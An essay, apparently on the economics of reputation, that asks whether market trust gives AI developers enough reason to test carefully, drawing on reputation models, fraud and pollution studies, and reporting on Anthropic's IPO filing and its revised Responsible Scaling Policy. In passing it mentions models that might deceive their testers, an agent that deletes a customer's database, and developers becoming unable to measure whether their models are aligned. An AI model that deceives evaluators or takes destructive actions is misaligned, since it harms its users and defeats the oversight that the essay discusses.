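Buyers may learn from breakthroughs that only a good product can achieve. The article's January 2010 working version gives a successful biotech trial and an actor's Oscar as examples. A breakthrough raises the firm's reputation to the maximum, so a firm gains less from one the more people already trust it, and gains nothing if everybody does. The incentive to invest therefore falls as reputation rises. After a breakthrough, the firm stops investing and relies on its reputation. That reputation slowly declines because buyers know the firm has stopped investing, and when it has fallen far enough, the firm starts investing again.

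#### Bad news

Buyers may instead learn from breakdowns that only a bad product can suffer, such as an exploding computer battery. A breakdown destroys the firm's reputation, and the firm with the best reputation has the most to lose, so in this case the incentive to invest rises with reputation.

A firm with a poor reputation stops investing because it has little left to protect. Buyers expect this, and their low expectations keep its reputation from recovering even if it does invest. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call this trap a "shirk-hole". Their model has no single reputation level at which firms stop investing, because the level depends partly on what buyers expect. Two equally capable firms can therefore end up at opposite extremes of reputation because one had an early accident.

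Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn say a study of eBay by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu is consistent with this case. Sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it and to leave. But some may have decided to leave first and then stopped trying, which would produce the same pattern.

#### Ambiguous news

Most news is inconclusive, since careful firms also have accidents. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that, for some kinds of ambiguous news and if investment is cheap, firms with low and middling reputations invest while those at the very top do not. This is because people who are nearly certain of something hardly change their minds. A failure that is ten times as likely with a careless maker as with a careful one lowers a reputation of 0.5 to about 0.09, but a reputation of 0.999 only to about 0.99. If price is proportional to reputation, the most trusted maker loses less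 than 1% of its price, and people may forget the failure after one good year.

*A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) presents a later model in which unsuccessful firms can leave the market. In this model, a firm invests little just after a breakthrough, invests more as time passes, and then cuts back again if no new breakthrough comes.

### Which kind of news reveals AI safety?

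Clear good news about AI safety is scarce because it must be something a careless developer could not achieve. A year without disaster doesn't qualify, since careless developers have such years too. An audit that could rule out deception would qualify, but Brundage and colleagues judge that such audits are not yet feasible. Celebrated safety research is good news of a kind, but it shows what the company's researchers can do, not how carefully the company tested its latest model. If customers take it as proof of both, the company can rely on it instead of testing carefully.

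Bad news is easier to imagine. A former employee might publish evidence of skipped tests, or a model might cause harm for which its developer is plainly responsible. If people learn about safety mostly from bad news, the most trusted developers have the strongest reason to take care. The worry is then that developers with a poor reputation may decide they have nothing left to protect.

Even a trusted developer will not invest in safety for the sake of its reputation if carelessness comes to light too rarely. In the bad-news case, suppose that a good product is worth 1 a year to buyers and that keeping it good costs the firm $c$ a year. Let $k$ be how often per year quality becomes obsolete, $b$ how often per year a bad product breaks down, and $r$ the discount rate. From the equations of Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, it follows that even a perfectly trusted firm invests only if

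$$\frac{k\,b\,(1-c)}{r\,(r+k+b)} \;\ge\; c.$$

The left side is the firm's gain from investing, and the right side is the cost. Suppose investment costs 0.2, quality becomes obsolete every two years on average ($k = 0.5$) and the discount rate is 0.1. If a bad product breaks down every two years on average ($b = 0.5$), the gain is about 1.8, nine times the cost. If it breaks down only once in fifty years ($b = 0.02$), the gain is about 0.13 and no firm invests, whatever its reputation. In both cases, buyers value the investment far above its cost.

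A developer's reputation may therefore keep it careful about faults that users soon notice, such as invented citations, but do almost nothing to prevent rare disasters. A disaster would do far more harm than the model's breakdowns, but a firm can lose only what it has, so the size of the harm cannot fully offset its rarity.

Some harms would not count as bad news for any particular developer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. If a model gradually made fraud easier, for instance, the victims might never learn which model the fraudsters had used.

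Much of the safety news that reaches the public is ambiguous, because a developer that looks hard for dangerous behaviour and publishes what it finds will generate more alarming headlines than one that doesn't look. Customers who understand this will discount the headlines, which is fair to careful developers but also makes it easier for a trusted developer to take less care. This applies to people who are already nearly certain that the developer is careful, perhaps its keenest customers. Sceptics can still be persuaded, so a developer that needs their business or approval has more reason to keep up its safety work.

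### Who inside the company spends its reputation

A lapse can also hurt the company as a whole and still benefit the people who decide on it, such as shareholders who are about to sell. Suppose the developer with a future premium worth $500 million skips its tests, gains $100 million, and is certain to lose the whole premium when outsiders find out a year later. The company is $400 million worse off. An investor who owns 1% and keeps the shares gains $1 million from the lapse and loses $5 million. An investor who sells the same stake before the discovery also gains $1 million, but the buyer, who believes the premium will last, bears the $5 million loss. A stock-market listing makes such sales easier, although investors who suspect a lapse will offer less.

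*Ownership, governance, and the brand-capital firm* (Noe, Rebello and Rietz, 2017) describes large firms whose customers know few or none of the employees. These customers trust the firm's oversight system, which is the controls and culture that should stop employees from cutting corners. Managers work under the system every day, so they are the first to learn whether it works. If managers who own few or no shares exploit a flaw in it, they keep the gain and the owners bear the damage to the brand. Noe and colleagues conclude that owners need both a partly effective oversight system and deferred pay, which managers receive only if customers later still pay a high price for the product. An AI developer's safety framework is part of such an oversight system, and the staff who apply it know far better than customers how much it restrains anyone.

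#### Owners and hired managers

Noe, Rebello and Rietz (2025), in *Governance, Reputation, Crises and Recovery*, find that whether a company is safest when its owner runs it depends on how much customers trust the company to begin with. In their model, a firm sells a product in two periods. Whoever runs it can cut corners and pocket 0.06, where a good product is worth 1 to customers. If they do, the product turns out bad 95% of the time. Customers' initial trust is the chance they give that the person in charge would never cut corners.

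With initial trust of 25%, an owner who runs the firm expects to earn 0.237 in the second period if she was honest in the first, but only 0.086 if she wasn't. The difference is much more than 0.06, so she is honest. With initial trust of 12.5%, she expects 0.118 if she was honest and 0.080 if she wasn't. She would lose only 0.038 by cheating, so she cheats at least some of the time.

A hired manager is different because the owner can dismiss her. A bonus of just 0.0032 for a clean record is enough to keep her honest, because if dismissed she would also lose the chance to pocket 0.06 in the second period. Customers can see her contract, so they pay more for the product. At the lower level of trust, the bonus raises the owner's expected profit from 0.19 to 0.94. But a stronger reputation can make the owner less willing to pay for this safeguard, because the bonus adds little to the price when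 customers already trust the firm a great deal. The owner may then prefer to save the money and take the risk.

The prospect of repairing a reputation also makes people more willing to damage it. In the model, a firm that customers catch cheating can pay to try to reform, with a one-in-ten chance of success. If reform were impossible, the owner with initial trust of 12.5% would expect a second-period payoff of only about 0.006 after cheating, rather than 0.080, and would therefore be honest.

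Noe and colleagues tested these predictions on business students at the University of Iowa. Where the model predicted more cheating by owners than by hired managers, the students who played owners cheated significantly more, and the possibility of reform increased cheating. But the experimenters set the managers' bonus themselves, at nearly ten times what the model required, so the results show how people respond to such pay, not whether real owners would offer it.

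#### Well-known leaders and unknown managers

The heads of the leading AI developers are well known. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic's filing to go public included the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors. A leader whose reputation is so closely tied to the company's has a personal reason to protect both.

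When a manager shortens a safety test to meet a launch date, few people outside the company would know her name. If the company rewards her for launching on time and she changes jobs before anyone discovers the shortcut, she gains even though the company loses.

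## Whether the economics of product quality applies to AI safety

Economists developed the theory of seller reputation for goods such as aspirin and car repairs. It gives an AI developer a reason to be careful only if five things are true:

- Customers, staff or investors value safety enough to reward it.
- They find out when the company has been careless.
- They react soon enough to matter to a company in a race.
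- The victims of its carelessness are people who can stop doing business with it.
- The company at fault bears the loss itself, instead of sharing it with its rivals.

All five are roughly true of a coding assistant that keeps writing faulty programs, but most are doubtful or false for a model that helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers.

### Do people reward safety?

Dario Amodei credits Anthropic's safety-first image with assuring corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors', according to Gioino (2026) in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*. Amodei is not a neutral source, but at least one outside analysis makes a similar point. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats misbehaving models as an operational risk that grows as AI agents get more access to real systems, and lists damage to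 business customers' trust among the possible consequences. Anthropic therefore probably has trust to lose, but neither source estimates how much customers pay for it.

In mid-2026, many business buyers were worrying about price. An early investor in Anthropic said that companies were realizing how much they spent on its model Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Such buyers may still require a minimum level of safety, then choose by price and ability among the models that meet it. A developer would then have to reach that minimum but would earn nothing extra for exceeding it.

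Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers this disappointing by the company's standards and blames a rough patch in the practical quality of its models, an impressive rival from OpenAI and problems over data retention. This is one observer's reading of a single quarter, but in his account customers respond to how useful a model is and what happens to their own data, not to how safe it is for anyone else.

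Consumers seem willing to use products they distrust, so their distrust may do little harm to sellers. Gioino cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, while use kept rising.

A reputation for safety can also drive customers away. In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic warns investors that its positions on safety could bring political backlash or disproportionate regulation, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. According to Nolan, the company also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could seriously harm its reputation however the courts rule, and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The Department of War says it has already moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, according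 to Fortune (2026). The premium $\pi$ in the no-cheating condition is therefore a sum over many audiences, and for some of them it is negative. However, that dispute was about which uses Anthropic would allow, so it is little evidence of how buyers value careful testing.

The warnings in the filing are weak evidence of what Anthropic expects. As The State of AI points out, a company makes such statements under legal liability. It has good reason to list every harm it can think of, likely or not. A company's choice of emphasis may be more informative. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects, but Mowshowitz finds that the rest of the document plays down how much the company would pay for safety. If investors saw safety spending as a way of earning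 more later, Anthropic would have less reason to play it down.

Investors have not visibly punished AI companies for weakening their safety promises. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. Its revenue was growing so fast that a modest penalty could easily have gone unnoticed. If Anthropic's shares start trading, their price movements in the days around such news would be a better test.

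In September 2026, four leading American developers endorsed a possible pause in AI development, and global markets fell the following Monday. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, attributes the fall to worries about how a slowdown would affect economies around the world. Investors who think this way would prefer that safety work not delay development much. A single company's shareholders might think differently if its carelessness threatened their own money, but this episode didn't test that.

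Staff probably care more about a company's safety reputation than any other audience does. The State of AI describes a researcher, Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Coxon told *The Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. One recruit proves little about the rest, but when researchers are scarce, a company they think is careful may well attract better applicants or keep them for less money. This part of the premium doesn't depend on customers paying more for safety.

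### Do they find out about lapses?

People who use a model every day notice many of its faults. Trent (2026), in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, cites surveys in which 46% of software developers actively distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and nearly half of consumers had abandoned an interaction because they didn't trust the information. Trent doesn't identify the surveys, so the numbers are only a rough guide. But an AI company that neglected accuracy would hear about it from customers fairly soon.

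Customers get no such feedback about rare disasters, so they need somebody else to check, as they do with company accounts.

Accounting shows how much checking it can take to deter dishonesty. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 actions that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Department of Justice began against companies for false accounting between 1978 and 2002. In the same years, 1,455 companies corrected published accounts. The authorities caught about 40% of offenders if all those corrections followed misconduct, and about 80% if only half did. Karpoff and colleagues call these estimates very rough, and counting misconduct that never led to a correction would lower them. The rate is still high enough to worry a dishonest manager, though it depends on a legal system that AI safety lacks. American companies must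 keep accurate books, and since 1977 the SEC has been able to prosecute false accounting without proving intent.

California and New York now require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. But Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that these laws leave companies to verify their own compliance. The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, tries to check compliance by reading their documents closely. In February 2026, Google released a stronger version of its Deep Think mode and said that its tests of an older model covered the new version. A second release a week later suggested to the group that the mode had been running on a new model all along. Google said that it had run additional tests and found the model safe. It took specialists to spot the discrepancy, and even they could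 not tell whether it had made anyone less safe.

Developers may also fail to notice their own lapses. According to Nolan, Anthropic tells investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, and that it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. The theory of reputation assumes that sellers know when they are cheating. A premium can't deter a lapse that nobody inside the company has noticed, although it can still give the company a reason to look harder for lapses.

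### Does the loss come soon enough?

A company in a race may care much less about its income in ten years than an aspirin maker does. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Managers who believe this will treat the next few years as decisive. They may also doubt that today's customers and reputation will matter much afterwards.

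Take again the developer that gains $100 million by skipping its safety tests, has a discount rate of 10%, and is certain to lose its whole premium of $50 million a year when outsiders find out. Suppose that they take $n$ years to do so, and that after year $T$ its present reputation no longer affects its income. The cost of the lapse is then

$$\frac{\pi}{r}\left[\frac{1}{(1+r)^{n}} - \frac{1}{(1+r)^{T}}\right].$$

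The table gives this cost in millions of dollars.

| Years until today's reputation stops mattering ($T$) | Discovery at once | Discovery after 1 year | Discovery after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87 | 41 | 0 |
| 3 | 124 | 79 | 38 |
| 5 | 190 | 144 | 103 |
| 10 | 307 | 262 | 220 |
| Never | 500 | 455 | 413 |

If a developer's reputation will always matter, the developer should run the tests even if outsiders would need two years to discover that it skipped them. If it expects AI to take over AI research in three years and decide the race, a one-year delay in discovery is enough to make skipping the tests profitable. If it expects this to happen in two years, skipping them is profitable even if outsiders find out immediately.

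A race also increases what a company gains from a lapse in safety. In an invented example, releasing a month earlier improves a company's chance of winning by one percentage point, and winning is worth $1 trillion. The month is then worth $10 billion, and a future premium of $500 million would matter little by comparison. A company with a real chance at such a prize would also have a larger premium to lose, but the prize can grow with each month's lead, while the premium depends on how much customers care about safety.

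This reasoning is weakest in assuming that reputation stops mattering once the race is over. A company whose AI could do most research by itself would presumably still need electricity, chips and a government willing to let it operate. Officials might care more than ever whether it had been honest. If managers expect this, $T$ is effectively much longer than the race, and a lapse now could lead officials to refuse them permission to continue when they most want it.

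If an AI company were publicly traded, part of the loss from a safety lapse would come sooner. Share prices fall as soon as investors expect lower profits, even if profits fall years later. But the price can react only to lapses investors know about, and it would fall less if they also expected the AI race to end soon.

### Are the victims people who can leave?

Customers have more reason to leave a company that has harmed them than one that has harmed somebody else. Studies of accounting fraud and of pollution suggest that who was harmed makes a large difference to how much the company loses.

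#### Fraud against investors

When news of the false accounting came out, the companies in the study by Karpoff and colleagues lost 38% of their market value on average. Part of that loss was a correction of inflated share prices. If false accounts lead investors to value a $150 million company at $165 million, its value should drop by $15 million when they learn the truth, even if nobody thinks worse of its managers. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this correction from the assets each company later wrote off. They then subtracted the correction, fines and shareholder lawsuit settlements from the total loss, and counted the rest as lost reputation.

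For the 384 companies with enough data, the correction of their inflated value made up 24.5% of the total loss, legal penalties 8.8% and lost reputation 66.6%. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 came from lost reputation.

A remainder like this also includes the time managers spent on the investigation and the cost of new controls, neither of which depends on what outsiders believe. But about half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so the study leaves out some of their losses. The reputational loss was larger for companies that relied more on unwritten understandings with the people they dealt with, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts.

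#### Pollution of other people's air and water

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental law also lost market value, but only about as much as they had to pay in legal penalties. Legal penalties therefore accounted for most of the loss, and damage to reputation added little.

The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova. The study measured how far each company's share price moved, beyond what one would expect, in the two days around the first press report.

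| | Accounting fraud | Environmental violations |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 585, from 1978 to 2002 | 478, from 1980 to 2000 |
| Average fall in market value | 38% | 1.69% on a first allegation, 1.58% on formal charges |
| Legal penalties | 8.8% of the loss | About as large as the loss |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% of the loss | About 20.5% of the loss, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

The falls in the second row aren't strictly comparable, because the fraud study added up the effects of a series of announcements about each company. The contrast in the last row is more informative. Where penalty data were available, fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while its shares had lost only 0.62%. The shares fell by less than these direct costs, so there is no visible reputational penalty.

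Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reran the original analysis and then repeated it on newer cases. In the newer cases share prices fell less, and the average reputational penalty was still insignificant, despite the growth of social media and campaigns for responsible investing since 2000.

#### Why third-party harm costs so little reputation

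A company that lies in its accounts cheats investors whose money it will need again. Those investors will demand higher returns, and customers and suppliers may wonder what else the company has lied about. By contrast, a steel mill that poisons a river harms people downstream who probably never bought its steel. The mill's customers may be disgusted, but the steel is as good as before, so a buyer who switches to a more expensive supplier pays more only because of that disgust.

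AI developers can do both kinds of harm. If a model leaks a customer's files or an agent deletes its database, the victim is the customer, and the fraud study is the better guide. If a criminal uses a model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners have no contract with the developer to cancel. The worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons, are almost all of this second kind. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. The omission is unsurprising in a document meant to inform investors, but it shows that the legal pressure to disclose comes from obligations to them.

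The comparison with pollution may be too pessimistic. Customers learn nothing about the quality of a mill's steel from the river it pollutes, but they may learn a good deal about an AI developer from a model that helps criminals, because the same teams often test for misuse and for the failures that hurt customers. A bank that sees a developer miss a misuse risk may reasonably worry that it has also missed failures that would hurt the bank. Staff can also resign over harm to strangers. The size of these effects is unknown because no comparable study of AI companies exists, and there have so far been too few clear cases to conduct one.

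#### A company can lose only what it has

Even if every customer left at once, the owners could lose no more than the company was worth. Olson reports that Anthropic was expected to seek a valuation of about $2 trillion. Suppose a company of that size could skip a safeguard, but doing so would raise the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. The expected harm to the world would be $20 billion, while the owners' expected loss would be at most $2 billion, even if the catastrophe were certain to bankrupt the company. If skipping the safeguard earned the company $5 billion, its owners would gain from a decision that left the world $15 billion worse off.

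Insurance could cover only part of the gap. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The pollution studies suggest that legal penalties have to deter harm where reputation doesn't, but these penalties are small too. Gallagher notes that California's law caps them at $1 million per violation, a negligible amount for a company worth $2 trillion.

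AI company executives would probably die in a disaster that killed most people, so they have a strong personal reason to avoid one. That reason has nothing to do with reputation, and it doesn't motivate a manager who sincerely thinks the risk is negligible.

### Does the company at fault bear the loss?

If customers blame the whole industry for one company's lapse, its rivals bear part of the loss. Suppose news of the skipped tests destroys $500 million of future premium, spread equally across five developers. The company that skipped the tests loses $100 million, which is what it gained by skipping them, and its four careful competitors lose $400 million between them. A company that improves the industry's reputation by being careful likewise gets only a fifth of the benefit.

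Economists call a group's shared reputation its collective reputation, which Jean Tirole modelled in the 1990s. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) summarises his model as one in which a group's reputation combines those of its members, and the same group can settle into a state with little corruption or a lot. The intuition is that if outsiders expect everyone in the group to cheat, they give its honest members little credit, so members gain less from honesty and more of them cheat.

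Neeman and colleagues mention two real examples. Shoppers who have a bad experience with one seller on a site like eBay are less likely to buy from any seller there again. According to one study, the quality of Washington State apples declined in the 1990s because the state had so many growers that each had only a small stake in protecting their shared name.

#### When a shared name helps

In their own model, sharing a reputation isn't always bad. They imagine two limousine drivers who work for one company. Passengers can read the last two reviews before they pay, and only a competent driver can improve the ride by making an effort. If the company publishes the drivers' names with the reviews, each driver has his own record; otherwise, passengers judge both drivers by the same record.

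With a shared record, each driver is tempted to let the other do the work. But the shared record is also harder to interpret, so passengers never become very sure of either driver, and good reviews keep mattering to both. A driver with a perfect record of his own could slack off because one more good review would hardly raise his standing. Neeman and colleagues find that this advantage of a shared record can outweigh the temptation to free-ride if the drivers are impatient enough, especially if passengers already think that most drivers are competent.

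The result depends on customers who can't tell sellers apart. AI developers in a race fit it in other ways, since they are impatient and most people assume they are competent. But buyers of AI models know whose model they are using, and the Department of War had no trouble leaving one developer for others. The company at fault therefore probably bears most of the loss when a model is unreliable in everyday use. People find it much harder to compare how careful companies are in preventing catastrophes, so they are more likely to judge the industry as a whole on that.

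#### What the polls can tell us

Public opinion of that industry was poor in 2026. Gioino reports a Gallup survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said that AI did more harm than good, up sharply from the year before. Trust in businesses' use of AI also fell, after rising for two years. In a Pew survey, most Americans said that AI was advancing too fast, and only a small minority expected its effect over the next two decades to be positive on balance. Trent writes that about 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, again without naming the pollster.

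These polls were about AI or AI companies in general. They show that the collective reputation is bad, but not whether people would distinguish a careful company from a careless one. To find that out, a pollster would have to ask about named companies before and after an incident at one of them.

Olson's reporting suggests that some influential people don't make the distinction, or at least don't reward it. When the four developers endorsed a possible pause, critics suspected them of wanting to preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere in proposing new regulation, but said it would also be good for Amodei's business. Skeptics also distrusted METR, an outside organisation that tests models, because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. If a company can't get credit even for proposals that might slow it down, it has little reason to expect credit for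 less visible and cheaper kinds of care.

Talking about safety may damage the industry's shared reputation. Gioino compares Anthropic with the airlines, which by the 1930s had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in their advertisements, because these might remind people of a crash. On this view, a developer that advertises its safety also tells the public that the industry is dangerous. Amodei disagrees, and blames the public's mood on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised. Either could be right. But airlines could keep quiet because regulators made sure their planes were safe, whereas the public would have to take even more on trust if an AI developer kept quiet.

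### Competition for trust against pressure from investors

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about where competition leads. Amodei has long argued for what he calls a "race to the top". If one company attracts customers and recruits by being visibly more careful, its rivals have to copy it or lose them. This raises the standard of the whole industry, and the first company then has to do even better to stand out.

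Alan Greenspan, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, made a broader claim like this in 1963, writing that every businessman had a selfish interest in a reputation for honest dealing and good products. Atkeson and colleagues compare this with his testimony to Congress in 2008, after the financial crisis, when he said he was in "a state of shocked disbelief" that lenders' self-interest had failed to protect even their own shareholders.

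There is some evidence for a race to the top. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all have safety frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 the major American developers promised governments that they would follow theirs. Gallagher cites a count of 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. But publishing a framework takes little effort, and rivals under pressure to look careful would copy the easy, visible part first. The source of the count also warned that nobody yet knew how well the frameworks worked.

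Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht took the opposite view in July 2024. In the passages that Gallagher quotes and summarises, they argue that companies will easily discard their safety policies once these become inconvenient. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and the investors and computing firms that make this possible will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. A company must therefore behave in much the same way whether or not its founders care deeply about safety, or it will lose the resources it needs to stay ahead.

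Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment fits this prediction. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, since finding them could have forced a very costly slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. If his account is right, the promise had at least some force, because it made the company uncomfortable.

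Investors may not be the main source of that pressure, though. Anthropic has arranged its shares so that its seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. Outside shareholders could not easily stop a costly safety measure. The company is also not short of cash. Mowshowitz calculates that it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. It can pay for those only if its revenue keeps growing, which requires models at least as good as its rivals'. Hermle and Leicht's conclusion could therefore be right even where shareholders have almost no say.

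Both positions can be true of different promises. Competition for trust should keep companies taking precautions that cost less than the premium they earn, such as better protection of customers' data. It will not make a company keep a promise to stop for six months while rivals continue, unless customers would pay enough to make up for the lost progress. Nothing in the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they would. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will unilaterally let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that the rest of its plan for slowing down has to apply to the whole industry.

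A defender of the race to the top can reply that a company need only keep a costly promise until governments make it compulsory for everyone, because keeping it then no longer puts the company at a disadvantage. California, New York and the European Union did base their rules on the developers' own frameworks, but they left most of the content to the developers, who can still weaken it when it becomes expensive.

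## How to tell exploiting a reputation from honestly changing a policy

A developer that weakens one of its own safety rules may be living off people's trust, or it may have found out that the rule was a bad one. The two can look the same in a headline. Anyone who accuses a company of spending its reputation should be able to show four things:

- Customers, staff or others relied on a belief about the company's conduct.
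- The company gained from that belief.
- Its conduct fell short of the belief.
- It knew about the gap and let people go on believing.

What people believed matters, even if it goes beyond what the company literally wrote. The company's gain from a false belief is what it earned minus what it would have earned if everyone had known the truth. Suppose customers pay a developer a premium of $50 million a year because they think it tests every model for a month, when it really tests for two weeks. If they would still pay a $30 million premium knowing this, the other $20 million a year comes from their mistake.

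### Four invented cases

Suppose this developer once did test for a month, as it had promised, but its managers then secretly cut testing to two weeks. Customers keep paying for a month of testing, the company keeps the extra $20 million a year, and the managers know what they are doing, so the case meets all four tests.

Now suppose the managers make the same cut but tell customers before the next release, explaining that new tools do the work faster. The decision may be unwise, and customers may pay less. But customers who hear the news no longer expect the month, so the company isn't gaining from a false belief. The date of the decision matters as well as the date of the announcement. Suppose a customer signed a three-year contract the week before the announcement because of the promised month. If the managers had already decided on the cut, they sold her something they did not intend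 to deliver, and announcing it afterwards doesn't change that.

An honest mistake is different again. A software fault might skip half the tests without anyone noticing. Customers relied on the tests, the company gained and its conduct fell short, but it didn't know about the fault. It stops being an honest mistake if an engineer finds the fault and the company keeps quiet. Anthropic disclosed some small lapses of its own in October 2024. It said it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do.

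The hardest case is a promise that people take to be stronger than it is. Suppose a developer writes that it aims to test its models for a month where practical, and many readers remember only the month. When a rival is about to release a model, the developer tests for two weeks. Everything it published is true, but people get less testing than they expected. Whether the developer is exploiting them depends on what it knows about the misreading and whether it tries to correct it. If its recruiters repeat the stronger version to job candidates, the developer is largely responsible for the candidates' misunderstanding.

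A promise to pause is harder to judge than a promise to test because the conditions for pausing may never arise. But a company already falls short of its promise to pause if its managers have decided that they would not do it. Similarly, an insurer that does not intend to pay fire claims gives its customers less than they think they are buying, even in a year without fires.

### What Anthropic promised before 2026 and what it promises now

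Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. For each level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help people with basic training make biological weapons, the policy called for a matching set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

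The promise had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that this footnote made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

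Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | Before | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a more dangerous model | Anthropic pauses, unless it invokes the clause about rivals | No general promise to pause, but a promise to delay in two situations |
| Protecting models from theft by states | A requirement for later capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
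| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
| Safeguards already in use | Required | Still required |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If it has such a model and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the company will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. As Williams and Freund describe the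 reversal, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

The rewrite also added three things, including a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic has met some of these goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

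The second addition is a Risk Report every three to six months, which can also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use. In these reports, the company must admit when a model poses a high risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve.

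The third is outside review of the Risk Reports. Anthropic must seek it only if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Williams and Freund welcome the new reports but say that for now Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Until July it also promised to show the full reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and to give the rest a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic attributes this change to its growth and the sensitivity of some details. The precaution is reasonable, but Anthropic had earlier offered the wide internal readership as a safeguard against misleading cuts.

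### The case for the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He thought of the original as a first version to improve on, and is frustrated that many people see any loosening as dishonourable. He accepts that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or giving up its freedom to change course, and says that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

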